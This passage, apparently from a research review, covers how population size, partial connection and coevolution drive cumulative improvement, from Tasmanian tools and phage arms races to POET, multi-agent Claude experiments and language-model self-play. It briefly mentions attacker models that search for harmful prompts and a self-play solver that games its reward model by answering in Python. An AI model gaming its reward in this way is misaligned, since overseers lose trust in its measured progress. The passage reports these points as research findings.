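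Logarithmic growth is still discouraging for anyone hoping to reach lifelike complexity by buying more computers. Each doubling of both limits adds the same amount, so ten more such increases would need a world 1,024 times as long, with room for about a million times as many organisms. Channon thinks matching nature's complexity will almost certainly require faster growth, perhaps through major transitions such as the one from single cells to multicellular bodies. Packard and colleagues also single out the question of how to improve on logarithmic growth.

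However, the evidence covers only three doublings, and over that range it is hard to tell a logarithm from a power law with a small exponent, which would eventually grow much faster. The evidence is also about gene counts rather than abilities. Geb's organisms have evolved to follow, fight, flee and mimic, but their behaviour is hard to interpret, so nobody knows whether the more complex ones can do more.

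### How many people a skill needs

Population size also matters because people can choose whom to copy. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled this effect to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians were using about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Some of the difference arose because Tasmanians lost tools they had once made. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared from the record.

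In the model, each of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Copying is imperfect, so the most likely result is a skill level $\alpha$ below that of the person copied. Results also vary, by an amount that $\beta$ measures, and a few learners end up better than their teacher through luck or experiment. With a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the average skill changes in each round by

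$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N).$$

The best of $N$ learners is on average $\beta \ln N$ above the group's mean. In the next round, the most likely result is $\alpha$ below that learner's, and the mean is $0.577\beta$ above the most likely result because the distribution has a long upper tail. The equation combines these terms as $\beta \ln N - \alpha + 0.577\beta$, which is the change in the group's mean from one round to the next.

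Skill improves only if the number of learners exceeds a critical size, which comes from setting the change to zero:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}.$$

A skill that is hard to copy has a high ratio $\alpha/\beta$. To sustain a skill, a group needs about 620 learners if the ratio is 7, about 1,700 if it is 8, and about 4,600 if it is 9. According to the equation, the hardest skill that a group of $N$ learners can sustain has $\alpha/\beta = 0.577 + \ln N$, so a group has to become 2.7 times as large to raise this ratio by one.

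Henrich estimated that, in a population of 4,000 Tasmanians, about 800 would have been learning any one skill, after excluding children, older adults and whichever sex did not do the task. If a pool of 4,000 learners shrinks to 800, a skill with a ratio of 8 goes from gaining $0.87\beta$ per round to losing $0.74\beta$, while a skill with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, though more slowly. The model can therefore explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

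A cold climate seems a poor explanation for the losses. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but harsher place and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process using seven tools. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north, which fits the model. But this is one comparison, chosen after the fact, and archaeologists still disagree about parts of the Tasmanian record, including whether the islanders ever relied on fishing.

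### The dispute over the evidence

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and its use in archaeology. They argue that the model's predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence, including the evidence it was meant to explain. They also object that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents rather than from the most skilled person. In simulations where everyone copies a parent or the most common behaviour, population size has no effect on skill. If people copy at random, it affects skill only within a certain range of sizes.

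A loss of skill also doesn't have to lead to a simpler technology. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets. Disease then kills some of its members, and the less skilled survivors catch 90. They might switch to hand lines, as the model assumes. But with fewer people to feed, they might also carry on as before, practise more, store more food or trade with their neighbours.

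The reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, points out that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person a fraction $p$ of the time and a parent otherwise, the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar{z} = p\,[-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)].$$

Learning from parents slows change, but the critical size stays the same unless $p$ is exactly zero. Henrich and colleagues cite field studies in which people first learn from their parents and then update if they see someone do better, especially in tasks where skill varies a lot. This answers the objection that the effect occurs only in an unrealistic extreme case.

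The answer is incomplete because the equation assumes that children copy their parents without loss, so skill neither rises nor falls when $p = 0$. If children also tended to fall a little short of their parents, a group that learned mostly from parents would need more people to maintain its skill, and the critical size would depend on $p$.

Field evidence is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. *Expanding the causal menu* reviews surveys of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of running short of food predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. It also quotes a later count by Collard and co-workers, in which more than two-thirds of the tests done by then did not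 support the population-size hypothesis.

Henrich and colleagues respond that many of these tests used the wrong measure of population. The theory concerns the number of people who share information, and a census of a small band omits the neighbours its members learn from. This is a fair point about hunter-gatherers, who often have wide networks. But the same objection applies to census-based results that support the theory. It also makes the theory hard to test on past populations, because contact between groups leaves fewer traces than tools do.

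Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who can learn from whom. In a computer game that Maxime Derex and co-workers ran in 2013, players made a simple tool and a more complex one. Larger groups lost less of their knowledge, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both tools in use. In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and co-workers varied the number of teachers instead. Learners who could watch five people got steadily better at image editing over ten laboratory generations, while those who could watch only one did not. In a second experiment that started with trained experts, knot-tying skills decayed faster among learners with one teacher than among those with five.

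These results make it hard to argue that population size never matters. But they can't show that it caused a particular change in prehistory, when people had years to practise and lived with the consequences of their choices.

### When full connection hurts

Groups can develop more complex solutions when not everyone can learn from everyone else. Derex and Robert Boyd found this in 2016 in another computer experiment, which compared groups of equal size. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing best and soon all had much the same solutions. Partly connected groups kept a wider range of solutions and combined them into complex ones that the fully connected groups never found.

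Full connection can be a disadvantage when a problem has several promising approaches. Suppose one approach quickly earns 10 points and another earns 8, while a combination of the two earns 50. In a fully connected group, everyone abandons the second approach as soon as the first pulls ahead, so nobody discovers the combination. If the group is split in two, one half may well stick with the second approach long enough to develop it. The halves still need some contact to combine their results.

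*Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models the same process in whole populations. Separate populations accumulate their own innovations, and migrants bring these together, which leads to further innovations. In the model, cultural complexity is a polynomial function of population size, so small changes in population have disproportionately large effects. Logarithmic returns are therefore a special case that appears when most discoveries are lost or compete with one another. Returns can be much better when each discovery can combine with many others.

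AI systems that search for better programs also use partial separation. FunSearch, which searches for new mathematics, divides its programs among "islands". It prompts a language model for each new program with earlier programs from only one island, so a success on one island doesn't immediately affect the others. Periodically, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's later system for improving algorithms, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve also use islands.

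The success of these systems is weak evidence that islands help, because each system also relies on a capable language model, a reliable automatic score and a good way of choosing which programs to build on. A direct test would compare islands with a single population given the same number of calls to the same model, and repeat both searches often enough to average out luck. The best amount of separation probably depends on the problem. If there is only one good approach, or if following the score reliably leads to the best one, islands just spread the effort more thinly.

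### Teams of AI agents

With language-model agents, researchers can directly vary how many agents there are and how they communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using its Claude Mythos Preview model to find security flaws in software. In one, 45 agents received the same instructions and searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. In the other, agents worked independently, each searching a part of the code that the researchers had assigned. The researchers measured resource use in tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces.

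| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws the other method missed | 254 | 9 |

The difference between the two groups is smaller than it looks from the totals. The coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of their findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents were confined to. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the cost per flaw comparable. The groups differed mainly in where they found flaws and what kinds they found, because the coordinating agents searched wherever seemed most promising, built their own tools and specialised.

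Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. But those 12 were more than half of everything the independent agents found, so the independent agents added less to the forum agents' findings than the forum agents added to theirs. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of talking from the benefit of choosing where to look. Separating them would require a third group of agents that could choose where to look but had no forum.

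Large groups of agents are well suited to finding flaws because one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Building a single piece of software is harder to divide among agents. In another experiment, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours making a text-based fantasy game. As teams grew, a smaller share of the proposed code changes made it into the finished program, and the share fell steeply for the older models. Among these older models, a team of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and one running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both teams completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

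Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided most conflicts by hardly working together, and each kept largely to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, regardless of the model or how the researchers organised the team, so better coordination did not produce better games.

Agents built on the same model are also much more alike than people are. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, more than half chose either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that compiles itself. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures, though they could have warned one another.

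This likeness reduces what a large population can contribute. In Henrich's equation, population size helps only through $\beta$, the spread in how learners interpret the same example. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the term with $\ln N$ nearly vanishes and a million learners do barely better than one. Random sampling and different histories make copies of a model differ somewhat, but the number of running agents can still be much larger than the number of different ideas they are trying.

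Communication also doesn't guarantee that a group will use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. All four agents had the facts that favoured the wrong option, but the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time. Groups of people make the same mistake, deciding based on what everyone already knows before the less widely known facts come out.

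### Where the logarithms come from

In the bacterial formula, the logarithm comes from exponential growth. A lineage that keeps doubling needs only ten more doublings to take over a population 1,000 times larger, so the fittest group gets only a little more time to pull ahead. In Henrich's model, the logarithm comes from taking the best of $N$ attempts, and it depends on how often learners are very lucky. With a bell curve, extreme luck is rarer than in his model, and the best attempt improves even more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\ln N}$. With a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a level $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, the best attempt improves as $\sqrt{N}$, so a group 1,000 times larger does about 32 times better. Geb's logarithm is a curve that fits the runs and has no similar derivation.

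The three logarithms also describe different things, namely how fast something improves, how far it can improve, and whether a skill grows or decays, so one is poor evidence for another. In all the cases, though, as individuals are added, some other shortage soon becomes the main limit. Asexual bacteria lack a way to combine their beneficial mutations, Geb's organisms run out of neurons, and agents built on one model run out of different things to try. Relieving that shortage can help more than adding more individuals.

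Comparisons between these systems also have to account for how each one passes on information. Borg, Buskell and colleagues, in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, note that a person can have any number of cultural "parents", can learn from people of the same age and can change their ways many times within a lifetime. A bacterium in Lenski's flasks has one parent and keeps almost exactly the genes it was born with. AI agents can share information even more freely than people, because a program or a set of notes can reach every agent at once without copying errors. Henrich's penalty for imperfect copying, $\alpha$, would then be near zero, and the danger would be the uniformity that perfect copying brings.

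Population size may not even be the right place to look for what keeps human technology growing. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, treat a whole society as a single unit with a set of technologies and a set of problems to solve. Let $C_T$ and $C_S$ be the complexity of the technologies and of the problems, and let $E$, between 0 and 1, measure how well the two match. The society's resources are then

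$$R = C_S E - C_T(1 - E).$$

In most of the simulations, the society eventually runs out of resources. Even a perfect match, with $E = 1$, yields at most $C_S$, so a society that never takes on more complex problems reaches a limit that better technology cannot raise. Resources can keep growing only if the problems change along with the technologies.

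## Environments that change with the learners

Coevolution is one source of new problems, because each rival's adaptations change what the other has to adapt to. For example, a virus that infects bacteria has to attach to a molecule on the cell's surface. If a mutation alters that molecule, the bacterium escapes infection and its descendants spread. The virus can then no longer attach to most of the cells it meets, so a mutant virus that fits the altered molecule has a large advantage. Once this mutant is common, the bacteria are vulnerable again and would benefit from a further change to their surface. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

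### A virus with a fixed or a moving target

Lenski's flasks contain no viruses, so his bacteria never face a rival of that kind that adapts to them. Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, measured how an adapting host affects a virus's evolution. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a virus, Φ2, and moved the cultures to fresh medium every two days, twelve times in all. In six populations they transferred 1% of the whole culture, so both the bacteria and the viruses kept their adaptations. In six others they killed the bacteria with chloroform at each transfer and gave the surviving viruses ten million cells of the original strain, so only the viruses kept theirs.

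The researchers then sequenced the viruses and measured how far each population had moved from the ancestor, counting common mutations more heavily than rare ones. The average genetic distance was 22.7 for viruses with evolving hosts and 11.1 for viruses with fixed hosts. The populations with evolving hosts also diverged more from one another. Differences between populations made up 45% of their genetic variation, compared with 6% when the host was fixed.

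The extra mutations seem to have come from the arms race rather than from a smaller population or more copying errors, because virus numbers were similar in both conditions and the extra change was concentrated in four genes for proteins that probably help the virus attach. Viruses that had adapted to the fixed host could not infect any of the coevolved bacteria. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* reports a similar speed-up in another virus, Qβ, which infects *E. coli*. This is good evidence that coevolution speeds up genetic change, but 24 days is too short to show whether the change would continue, and the doubling in genetic change does not mean that ability also doubled.

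### Change on a timetable

An evolving host keeps changing, so change alone might explain why the virus evolved faster. In the 2000s, Nadav Kashtan, Uri Alon and co-workers ran simulations in which the goal changed on a schedule, regardless of what the population did. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises the results and adds a mathematical model.

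One simulation evolved logic circuits with four inputs, $x$, $y$, $w$ and $z$, each either 0 or 1. The first goal was to detect when $x$ differs from $y$ and $w$ differs from $z$. The second was to detect when at least one of the pairs differs. The goal switched between the two every 20 generations, and the researchers recorded the median number of generations before a perfect circuit evolved from a random start. They compared this time, $T_{varying}$, with the time under a constant goal, $T_{fixed}$. Across goals of different difficulty, the speed-up followed

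$$\frac{T_{fixed}}{T_{varying}} \propto T_{fixed}^{\,0.7}, \quad \text{so} \quad T_{varying} \propto T_{fixed}^{\,0.3}.$$

A goal that takes 100 times as long to reach as another when both are held constant takes only about four times as long when the goals vary.

Switching helped because the goals had parts in common. The circuits evolved one module to compare $x$ with $y$, another to compare $w$ with $z$, and a third to combine the answers, so changing a few connections was enough to meet the new goal. Under a constant goal, evolution produced a circuit with 10 gates instead of 11, but it was not divided into modules. When the goals had no parts in common, switching usually disrupted the search and rarely sped it up.

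The mathematical model suggests why. Suppose a system has to produce an output $ax + by$, and evolution can adjust $a$ and $b$. One goal is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and 1, which any point on the line $a + b = 1$ achieves. The other is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, which requires $a - b = 1$. Large values of $a$ and $b$ also carry a small cost, $\varepsilon(a^2 + b^2)$. Under the first goal alone, the population quickly reaches the line, then creeps along it towards the cheapest point at a rate of only $2\varepsilon$. If the goals alternate rapidly, the population in effect faces the average of the two errors:

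$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b-1)^2 = (a-1)^2 + b^2.$$

The flat line is gone, and the error now falls towards $a = 1$, $b = 0$ from every direction at a rate of about 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 100 times as fast as the slow movement along the line. In this simple model, the population with a constant goal meets the goal before the slow part begins. The explanation applies to the circuits only if similar flat regions lie between a random start and a working circuit, which is plausible for hard problems.

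Changing the environment on a schedule can also do harm. In a December 2025 study, researchers at the University of Vermont and a colleague at Cambridge followed digital organisms for thousands of generations and found that changing the environment helped some populations reach higher fitness and hindered others. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* describes an experiment that moved coevolving *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 back and forth between rich and poor media. Rapid switching held back their arms race because it kept beneficial mutations from spreading through the population.

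### Digital hosts and their parasites

Researchers need a rival whose evolution they can stop or replay to separate the effect of change from the effect of the rival's response. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) describes such an experiment in Avida, the digital world of self-copying programs. Host programs gained resources by performing any of nine logic functions. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. The researchers scored each function from 1 to 5 by the number of basic operations it needed, but harder functions earned no extra resources.

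All populations started with one of the two simplest functions. The hardest function, which tests whether two inputs are equal, evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. It had evolved in 23 of 50 populations in an earlier Avida experiment without parasites, but there the researchers gave larger rewards for harder functions. The populations with parasites did almost as well without anyone deciding which steps to reward.

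Returning to an abandoned function seldom protected hosts for long, because individual parasites often performed four or five functions and could still infect types of host that had become rare. A host usually performed only one function, and the functions that parasites had not yet targeted tended to be harder. Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the parasites in several ways.

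| Treatment of the parasites | Average complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| Coevolving throughout | highest |
| Removed halfway through | below coevolution, above no parasites |
| Frozen in the mix present halfway through an earlier run | below coevolution, above no parasites |
| Replayed from an earlier run, without responding to the new hosts | below coevolution, above no parasites |
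| Coevolving as single mutants, one host against one parasite | about the same as no parasites |
| Absent throughout | lowest |

The one-against-one treatment kept an adapting opponent but removed the diverse parasite population, and the whole gain in complexity disappeared. Variety among opponents therefore mattered as much as their ability to adapt. The replayed parasites changed over time as real ones would, but they did not respond to the current hosts, and they produced less complexity. That comparison is imperfect because 30 host populations drove the replayed parasites extinct and then had no parasites to evade. The frozen parasites died out in only 3 of 49 runs, so they give better evidence that it matters for hosts and parasites to respond to each other.

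Parasites raised the plateau in host complexity but didn't remove it. When the researchers started hosts and parasites with the hardest function, the hosts at first escaped the parasites by evolving simpler functions, and their average complexity fell. It then levelled off at about the same level as in the runs that had started simple. Avida offered only nine functions in this experiment, so complexity had little room to keep rising.

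### Going round in circles

Coevolving rivals can keep changing without getting better. In a population playing rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper may replace rock, then scissors may replace paper, then rock may replace scissors. Each new champion beats the last, but the population ends up where it began.

A small example shows how many opponents are needed to prevent this. Suppose every player has a skill level and one of three styles, rock, paper or scissors. A player's margin of victory is their skill minus the opponent's, plus 3 if their style beats the opponent's or minus 3 if it loses. A learner who trains only against the latest champion, a rock player, gains 1 point from an extra level of skill but 3 points from switching to paper. If every learner takes the larger gain, the styles rotate forever and skill never rises.

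Training against earlier champions as well changes what is rewarded. The table gives the average margin for a newcomer no more skilled than its opponents.

| Opponents in the population | Newcomer plays rock | Newcomer plays paper | Newcomer plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| 1 rock, 1 paper | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 1 rock, 1 paper, 1 scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 rock, 2 paper, 1 scissors | −0.3 | +1.8 | −1.5 |

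If the population has one player of each style, a newcomer can average a positive score against it only by being more skilled. Three opponents with balanced styles are better than ten with unbalanced ones, so the number of distinct styles and their balance matter more than the number of opponents. If there are five styles and each beats two others, the population must include all five.

The number also depends on the test. If a newcomer has to beat every opponent instead of scoring well on average, one rock and one paper are enough to keep out anyone of equal skill. Adding scissors makes the test much harder, because every newcomer then has a bad match-up against at least one opponent and needs an advantage of more than three skill levels to win it.

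In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and co-workers compared real games of skill to a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width stands for the variety of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. This variety is greatest at middling skill and small among the very best and very worst strategies. A training population would therefore need the widest variety of opponents at middling skill and less variety near the top.

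AlphaStar, a 2019 system that learned the strategy game StarCraft II, was designed to train against varied opponents. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaStar's main agents trained against past versions, which kept them from forgetting what they had learned, and against "exploiters" that trained to find their weaknesses.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured how training against old opponents affects cycling, counted as the number of trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The experiments used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and altered the warriors. In each round, the system searched for a warrior that did well against earlier champions, then added it to the list of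 champions. Training against up to ten previous champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of cyclic trios by 77%.

The same work shows how narrow a learner can become when its opponent never changes. Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average program did so against only 27.9%, because each had specialised in its own training opponent. In the runs with many rounds, later champions did well against a growing share of human warriors they had never faced, even when the system kept only a short list of past champions. One warrior beat about 80% of them.

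Champions from 96 separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. That would fit the narrowing top of Czarnecki's picture, but the trend was weak. Within each run, behaviour was bound to settle somewhat because the test itself was changing less. Keeping every past opponent in the test prevents cycles, but it gradually makes the test almost fixed, because the newest of ten opponents makes up 10% of the test and the newest of a hundred only 1%.

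### When one side always wins

Coevolution stalls if one side wins so consistently that the other has nothing to learn from, a failure known as disengagement. Selection works only if some variants do better than others. When no virus can infect the new bacteria, a mutant that comes slightly closer to infecting them leaves no more descendants than the rest. Learning by trial and error has the same problem. An agent that wins one game in a thousand will win none in about 90% of batches of 100 games.

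Many early experiments with viruses and bacteria, most of them on *E. coli*, ended in disengagement when a resistant bacterium appeared that the virus could not evolve to infect. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that these experiments lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a cycle is bacterial resistance followed by a virus that overcomes it. Lenski and Levin argued that the bacteria had an inherent advantage because many different mutations could alter the molecule the virus attached to.

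The advantage is not universal. *P. fluorescens* and Φ2, the pair in Paterson's experiment, had earlier sustained cycles of resistance and counter-defence for about 400 bacterial generations, according to *Molecular evidence of parallel evolution in a cyanophage*. A lasting arms race seems to need rivals that can improve by similar amounts, and few experiments deliberately arrange this. Even in Avida, the parasites died out in 12 of the 50 coevolving populations.

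Adding more kinds of opponent can prevent cycles, but it can also upset the balance between the two sides. Betts, Gray and colleagues, in *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification*, found that a more diverse set of viruses made bacteria evolve faster and shifted selection from fluctuation towards steady escalation. But the bacteria became more resistant and the viruses less infectious, a trend that leads towards disengagement. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, found that two genotypes of the virus Φ2 limited the arms race compared with one. The studies varied different things, and two genotypes of one virus may offer much less variety than several kinds of virus. Still, adding more kinds of opponent does not reliably prolong a race.

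### Growing the world along with the agent

Even well-matched competitors can stop evolving new adaptations. Tierra, Thomas Ray's digital world from the early 1990s, started with a single self-copying program. Parasites evolved that could reproduce only with the help of longer programs, followed by resistant hosts and by programs that exploited the parasites. Yet *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) reports that every run eventually produced only changes that had no effect on fitness. Tierra's language let programs find, read and run one another's code, which made parasitism possible but left little scope for other relationships. Taylor contrasts this with Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which competed for a cube in a world with realistic physics. Their bodies could push, block and grab in ways nobody had specified in advance, and the contests produced some of the most impressive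 results in the field.

Another approach is to let the environment evolve too. Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley tried this in 2017 with mazes and the neural networks that solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. This kind of rule is called a minimal criterion, which sets a pass mark but doesn't rank those that pass. The mazes became more complex, and the networks continued to solve them. But if a new maze was slightly too hard for every current network, it disappeared at once, even if some network could soon have learned to solve it.

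Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) addressed this limitation by adding training in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET's obstacle courses have gaps, stumps and rough ground, and each course has its own simulated two-legged walker. POET starts with an easy course and an untrained walker. At regular intervals, it makes random changes to courses whose walkers are doing well. It discards the new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers and keeps the most unusual of the rest. When the population is full, POET moves the oldest course to an archive so that it can avoid creating that course again.

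While each walker trains on its own course, POET regularly tests walkers on one another's courses. If a visiting walker does better than the course's current walker, either immediately or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor replaces the current walker.

Wang and colleagues then tried to get the same results with simpler methods. Training a new walker directly on the hard courses that POET had solved did not work, and neither did a curriculum that led step by step from an easy course to a hard one. Within POET, the transfers were essential for solving increasingly difficult courses.

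Transfers help because a skill that is useless in the environment the designer cares about can be useful in another. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground, so training there would eliminate the habit. On a course with tall stumps, the same gait may be the best available. POET preserves such habits on the courses where they work and later tries them on others. Someone planning a curriculum would have to predict which detours will be useful. The comparison favours POET somewhat, though, because the test courses were ones that POET had already solved, and a different method might solve courses that POET never reaches.

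The original POET still plateaued because it described each course with a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and eventually had few new courses left to find. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that generates the terrain and can produce much more varied shapes. It also needed a new measure of how unusual a course is, since the old one compared the same few numbers.

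Their solution was to compare how courses rank the walkers. With five walkers, the ranks become −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose a new course moves the worst walker to first place and pushes each of the others down by one. The distance between the old and new rankings is

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 4 \times 0.25^2} \approx 1.12.$$

A course that looks different but leaves the order of the walkers unchanged has a distance of zero, so POET doesn't count it as new. The measure doesn't refer to stumps or gaps, so it could work in other domains. It depends on a varied set of walkers, because what is new about a course can't be detected if they all behave alike.

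The 2020 paper counted the new courses that each version created and then solved. The original version slowed to a halt after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version was still adding courses when the run ended. The improved algorithm and the richer terrain both contributed, but no algorithm could have invented courses that the old terrain description could not express.

Recent systems apply the same idea to agents built on language models, whose environments are websites, software and simulated people. Some task generators adjust difficulty to the agent's success rate, and others turn its failed attempts into new exercises. Zong and colleagues describe SEAD, in which a customer-service agent meets simulated users who become harder to deal with as it improves. In safety training, attackers that search for harmful prompts coevolve with defenders that learn to refuse them. One method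 disables attacks once it has found them, because attackers otherwise keep reusing the same few. Work on language models that write their own problems uses a similar loop.

Several methods avoid disengagement by looking for tasks on which the agent does worse than a stronger reference agent. If the agent scores 20 and the reference scores 90, the gap of 70 means the agent could probably learn the task. The gap is small on impossible tasks, where both score near zero, and on easy ones, where both score near 100. These methods work only while a stronger reference exists, which becomes a problem for agents at the frontier.

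Zong and colleagues argue that a fixed environment limits the experiences agents can learn from, and the results from Avida and POET support this claim. Zaman's frozen treatment would be a good direct test of it for agents that use software. Researchers could stop the task generator halfway through training, keep serving the same mix of tasks, and compare the agent's later progress with that of an agent whose tasks continued to adapt.

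## Information from outside the loop: language models that train themselves

Developers of a leading language model have no stronger model to help them choose its training tasks, and people write good new problems slowly. Self-play can get around both limits because the model writes its own problems and learns by solving them.

### One round of self-play

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which one language model both sets and solves problems about short computer programs. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input. For example, it might write a function that removes repeats from a list, sorts what is left and returns the third number, with the input 4, 1, 4, 1, 9. An executor, the software that runs Python programs, runs the function twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times, here 9. As solver, the model sees the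 program and the input and tries several times to predict the output. Attempts that match the executor's output are correct.

Both roles then learn from the scores. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The proposer's reward is one minus the success rate, here 0.75, but it is zero if all the attempts succeed or all fail. For the solver, many self-play systems subtract the problem's average score, here 0.25, from each attempt's score. A right answer then counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25, and training makes answers with positive values more likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem.

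Absolute Zero started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It improved Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with seven billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although Absolute Zero trained it only on problems about code. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter version and by 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two were still improving.

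Absolute Zero uses no outside data during self-play, but it does get outside help from the executor, which gives the correct output even for programs that the model cannot work out. The model also starts with what it learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text. How much it learned there seems to matter, since the same procedure raised the average score of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, by only 3.2 points.

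### When the model marks its own work

Most questions have no executor to settle them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a vote. They made two copies of a model, one to write mathematics problems and one to solve them. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If a share $p$ of the answers agree with it, the proposer's reward is

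$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The solver then trains on problems for which three to seven of the ten answers agreed.

A vote works well when mistakes are scattered. If the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer will usually win. But if it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, that wrong answer will usually win, and training will make it even more common. The filter increases this risk because it selects the problems the solver is least sure about.

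R-Zero's gains were short-lived. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, rose from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. As the problems got harder, the share of official answers that were correct, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Performance also peaked after the first round when one model played both roles, rather than a separate copy playing each.

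*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead used a reward model, a separate network trained to score answers. This made it possible to train on open-ended requests as well as problems with a single answer. GPT-4o then compared the self-play model's answers with those of the original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. An unchanged model would win a third of these comparisons and tie another third. The self-play model won 40.6%, almost the same as the 40.9% for a model trained on existing requests. Adding self-play after training on existing requests raised the win rate to 43.1%.

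In some runs the exchange degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when no one had asked for code. Kuba and colleagues added a second score, the original model's rating of the quality of each exchange, and report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But they do not show that the model kept improving, and they acknowledge that the reward model limits how good the solver can become. The system is also not entirely "data-free", because its reward model was trained on data.

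### Problems drawn from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why self-play stalls without outside information. First, errors compound because the model trains on questions and answers that nobody has checked. Second, the proposer knows no more than the solver, so it struggles to set a real challenge and drifts towards simpler, repetitive problems.

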